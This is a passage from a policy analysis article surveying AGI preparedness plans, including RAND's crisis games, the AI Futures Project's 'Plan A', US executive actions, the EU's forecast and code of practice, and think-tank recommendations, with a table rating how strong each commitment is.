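Here d is debt as a share of GDP, i is the interest rate, g is growth in GDP, and b is the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, interest and growth are both 4%, and the deficit is 2%. Debt then rises to 102%. If AI raises growth to 7%, debt instead falls to about 99%. But if lower wage taxes and more support for the unemployed also raise the deficit to 5%, debt is back at about 102%, so a treasury that counted only the extra growth would underestimate its debt.

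RAND approached the same problem through games in which players responded to a crisis. It ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026, most of them two hours long with 10 to 16 players. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies would become as powerful as governments.

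RAND recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a threshold. If a legislature needs nine months to pass an aid package and officials need three months to pay it out, approving the package beforehand cuts the delay from a year to three months. RAND also wants governments to test new forms of income support now, cooperate on taxing AI so that companies don't move their profits abroad, and learn to evaluate advanced models without relying on the companies' own reports.

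The games can't show how likely such a crisis is, because players had to assume that it had begun. The 26 games also aren't 26 independent forecasts, since all the players responded to similar briefings. They are more useful for finding gaps in preparation. A game might reveal, for example, that officials don't know which agency could send money to people who lose their jobs. Officials can see that this is a problem without knowing how likely the crisis is.

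### A plan to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project published the most ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and it recommends an international agreement to slow the last steps toward such AI, a proposal it calls "Plan A".

In the group's scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. They make AI research public so that governments can see what companies are doing, and they let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of a few years after the agreement.

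Like Aschenbrenner, the AI Futures Project takes early superhuman AI as its main case in this plan, but it draws the opposite conclusion about racing. It doesn't predict that governments will adopt the plan, only what would happen if they did. The group believes that most AI policies fail when someone writes out, year by year, how they would have to succeed, and it wanted to test its own policy that way.

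Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in it, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to undermine America. The scenario therefore tests the plan against foreign opposition but not against American politics. The agreement would have to survive at least two presidential elections before 2040. If, for illustration, each new administration had an 80% chance of keeping it, the chance of it surviving both elections would be 64%, without counting the chance that the Chinese government changes its mind.

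The plan's dates may also be too late. The group that wrote it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, so an agreement in 2029 would come about two years after the event it was supposed to precede. The group picked one timeline because a detailed scenario needs dates, and it wants governments to act sooner. But if its forecast is right, negotiators would have much less time than they have in the scenario.

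Alexander hopes readers will use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, readers can ask where it would eventually lead and whether that would be better than Plan A. These questions are useful even to readers who think the plan is hopeless, although a politician who wants to fix one immediate problem doesn't need a vision of 2040.

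### New words and new duties in the United States

The Trump administration's public language about AGI has changed. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Fourteen months later, President Trump told the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

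The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems, including how people could override them. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

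The act requires senior officials to consider AGI and gives them a deadline, but it doesn't assume that AGI is coming. This amounts to monitoring, along with the first steps of a contingency plan. Unless Congress extends it, the committee will expire at the end of 2027, around the time AGI would arrive under the earliest forecasts.

On September 29, 2026, the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and a one-page industry accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

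CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies promised to check whether their models act as intended, including through internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and no law requires the audits.

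On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its task is to keep America in the lead and to work with consumers, religious groups, infrastructure providers and industry. Its leaders are senior enough to change policy, but the announcement, as CBS News describes it, doesn't specify what capability would prompt them to act or what they would do.

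Renaming AI doesn't change any budget or model, and it may make planning harder. The government now calls a chatbot that schedules appointments at a benefits office "super intelligence," so planners won't be able to tell what a system can do from official reports that an agency has adopted "super intelligence." The outside audits are a more substantial change, and they would be useful whether or not AGI comes soon.

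### The European Commission's forecast for 2026

In a May 2025 speech about the European Union's budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought this would happen only around 2050.

In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, objecting that the Commission was repeating the marketing claims of American technology companies. In response to a request for documents, the Commission had said that it relied on its staff's professional knowledge and a literature review. Among its sources, it cited statements by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who all run companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

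The scientists were right to complain about the sources, but a forecast from people with a stake in it can still be fairly accurate. By late 2026 AI did very well on puzzles and mathematics but still struggled with work that needed judgement. The forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" was vague enough that both von der Leyen and her critics could claim to be right.

She could have made her budget argument without naming a year. The EU's next seven-year budget runs from 2028 through 2034. Even someone who gives AGI only a modest chance of arriving by 2034 has reason to keep some money uncommitted and to make it easier to move funds between programmes.

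The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps AI developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories that build the most advanced models have to assess several dangers, including loss of control over a model. The code therefore prepares for one possible consequence of AGI, and regulators can apply it without forecasting AGI or deciding whether a model qualifies as AGI.

### Britain, China and the United Nations

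Britain has invested mainly in finding out what AI can do. In October 2023, its Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, ranging from disappointing AI to highly capable systems whose safety remained uncertain. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before companies release them, and this monitoring would let officials act faster.

China's public plans focus on AI adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% penetration for intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. Readers who translate it as AGI may see a race to AGI that China's leaders didn't intend. The adoption targets make sense even if AGI never comes, and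 they give no sign that China's government has made AGI its main planning scenario, though its secret plans could differ.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 scientific experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, but its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't examine the use of AGI that worries Aschenbrenner most.

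Some people close to the UN want it to go further. In 2025, an expert group led by Jerome Glenn, who heads a network of futures researchers called the Millennium Project, recommended a UN convention on AGI. A council of former General Assembly presidents had convened the group, so its report isn't official UN policy. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) describes a July 2026 interview in which Glenn urged governments to run exercises on where AI might be in one, five and ten years. He also said he already saw early signs of superintelligence, a claim that few of the forecasters surveyed in 2026 would accept.

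### How strong the commitments are

| Plan or action | What its planners assume | What they have committed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's economic work | AGI could disrupt work slightly or completely | A research team | Contingency |
| OpenAI's industrial policy | Superintelligence is coming | Small grants and a workshop | Main case in words |
| Anthropic's work framework | Several outcomes are possible | $350 million | Contingency |
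| Plan A | Superhuman AI within 1 to 10 years | Nothing yet, since it needs governments | Main case |
| Canadian workshop | AGI is possible within five years | Advice to governments | Contingency |
| Pentagon committee | AGI could affect defence | A report due in January 2027 | Monitoring, with some contingency planning |
| White House accord | Advanced AI needs checks | Voluntary audits | Monitoring |
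| EU code of practice | Developers could lose control of a model | Risk assessments by signatories | Contingency |
| British testing | AI could develop in very different ways | A government institute | Monitoring |
| China's AI Plus | AI will spread quickly by 2030 | Adoption targets | No separate plan for AGI |
| UN panel | Governments need shared evidence | Experts and a yearly dialogue | Monitoring |

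None of these treats AGI as the only scenario. The boldest assumptions come from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, but only governments can pass laws or sign treaties, and they have mostly limited themselves to monitoring.

### Whether anyone knows what to do

This gap fits Timothy B. Lee's objection in Understanding AI that people who want policymakers to take AGI seriously don't explain what that means. A minister who accepts that AGI may arrive by 2030 can't tell from that advice what to do now.

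The economist Noah Smith made a similar objection in July 2026, when many well-known economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". The signatories warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for new incentives, guardrails and institutions. In *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, published on his blog Noahpinion, Smith explained that he refused to sign because the statement named no policies. He thought that if the organisers later proposed some, people would assume he supported them.

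Smith found one hint of a policy, the aim of steering AI towards work that complements people. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the text, has argued for this for over a decade. Smith thinks it is impossible, because inventors don't know how others will use a general technology. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. A vague statement can hide this kind of disagreement, because two economists can both want AI to benefit workers but disagree about whether a government can bring that about.

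Smith later published a much more specific answer, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It starts from the possibility that AI research will become fully automated. The researchers aren't sure that governments should slow it down, but they think slowing it later will be impossible without preparation now.

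They accept only measures that target serious and irreversible harm, don't hold back the use of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The measures also must not punish the more cautious laboratories and countries or create an agency that somebody could easily misuse. The 23 measures that meet these criteria cover seven areas, including transparency, government expertise, diplomacy and defences against disruption.

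If automated research became too dangerous, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Officials would have to define "too dangerous" beforehand. This plan combines a signpost with a prepared response, while OpenAI's statement about superintelligence offers only a direction.

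Some of the measures fit the "low-regret" label better than others. Fist and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. But China may respond by moving faster, and export restrictions cost American companies sales even if AGI never comes. Research on verifying what other countries do with their chips is easier to defend. Plan A needs it for an agreement with China, and a government that rejects Plan A could still use it to check a more limited deal.

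Lee's objection is no longer literally true. A minister can now choose from a negative income tax, emergency payments that legislators approve in advance, independent testing of models, and research on verification, all of which are specific enough to put into a budget. But the minister still lacks evidence that they would work under AGI, and there is no agreement on when the more costly ones should start.

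If the finance ministry adopted RAND's idea of emergency payments, it would have to choose a threshold for starting them. If payments began when wages' share of national income fell by one percentage point, an ordinary recession or a revision of the statistics might trigger them. If the ministry waited for a fall of three points, false alarms would be rarer, but in the earlier illustrative economy of 1,000 billion, workers would already have lost 30 billion a year. The ministry could reduce the risk by starting with small payments at one point and increasing them at three. Even without a forecast of AGI, its economists can use past recessions to estimate how often each threshold would have caused a false alarm.
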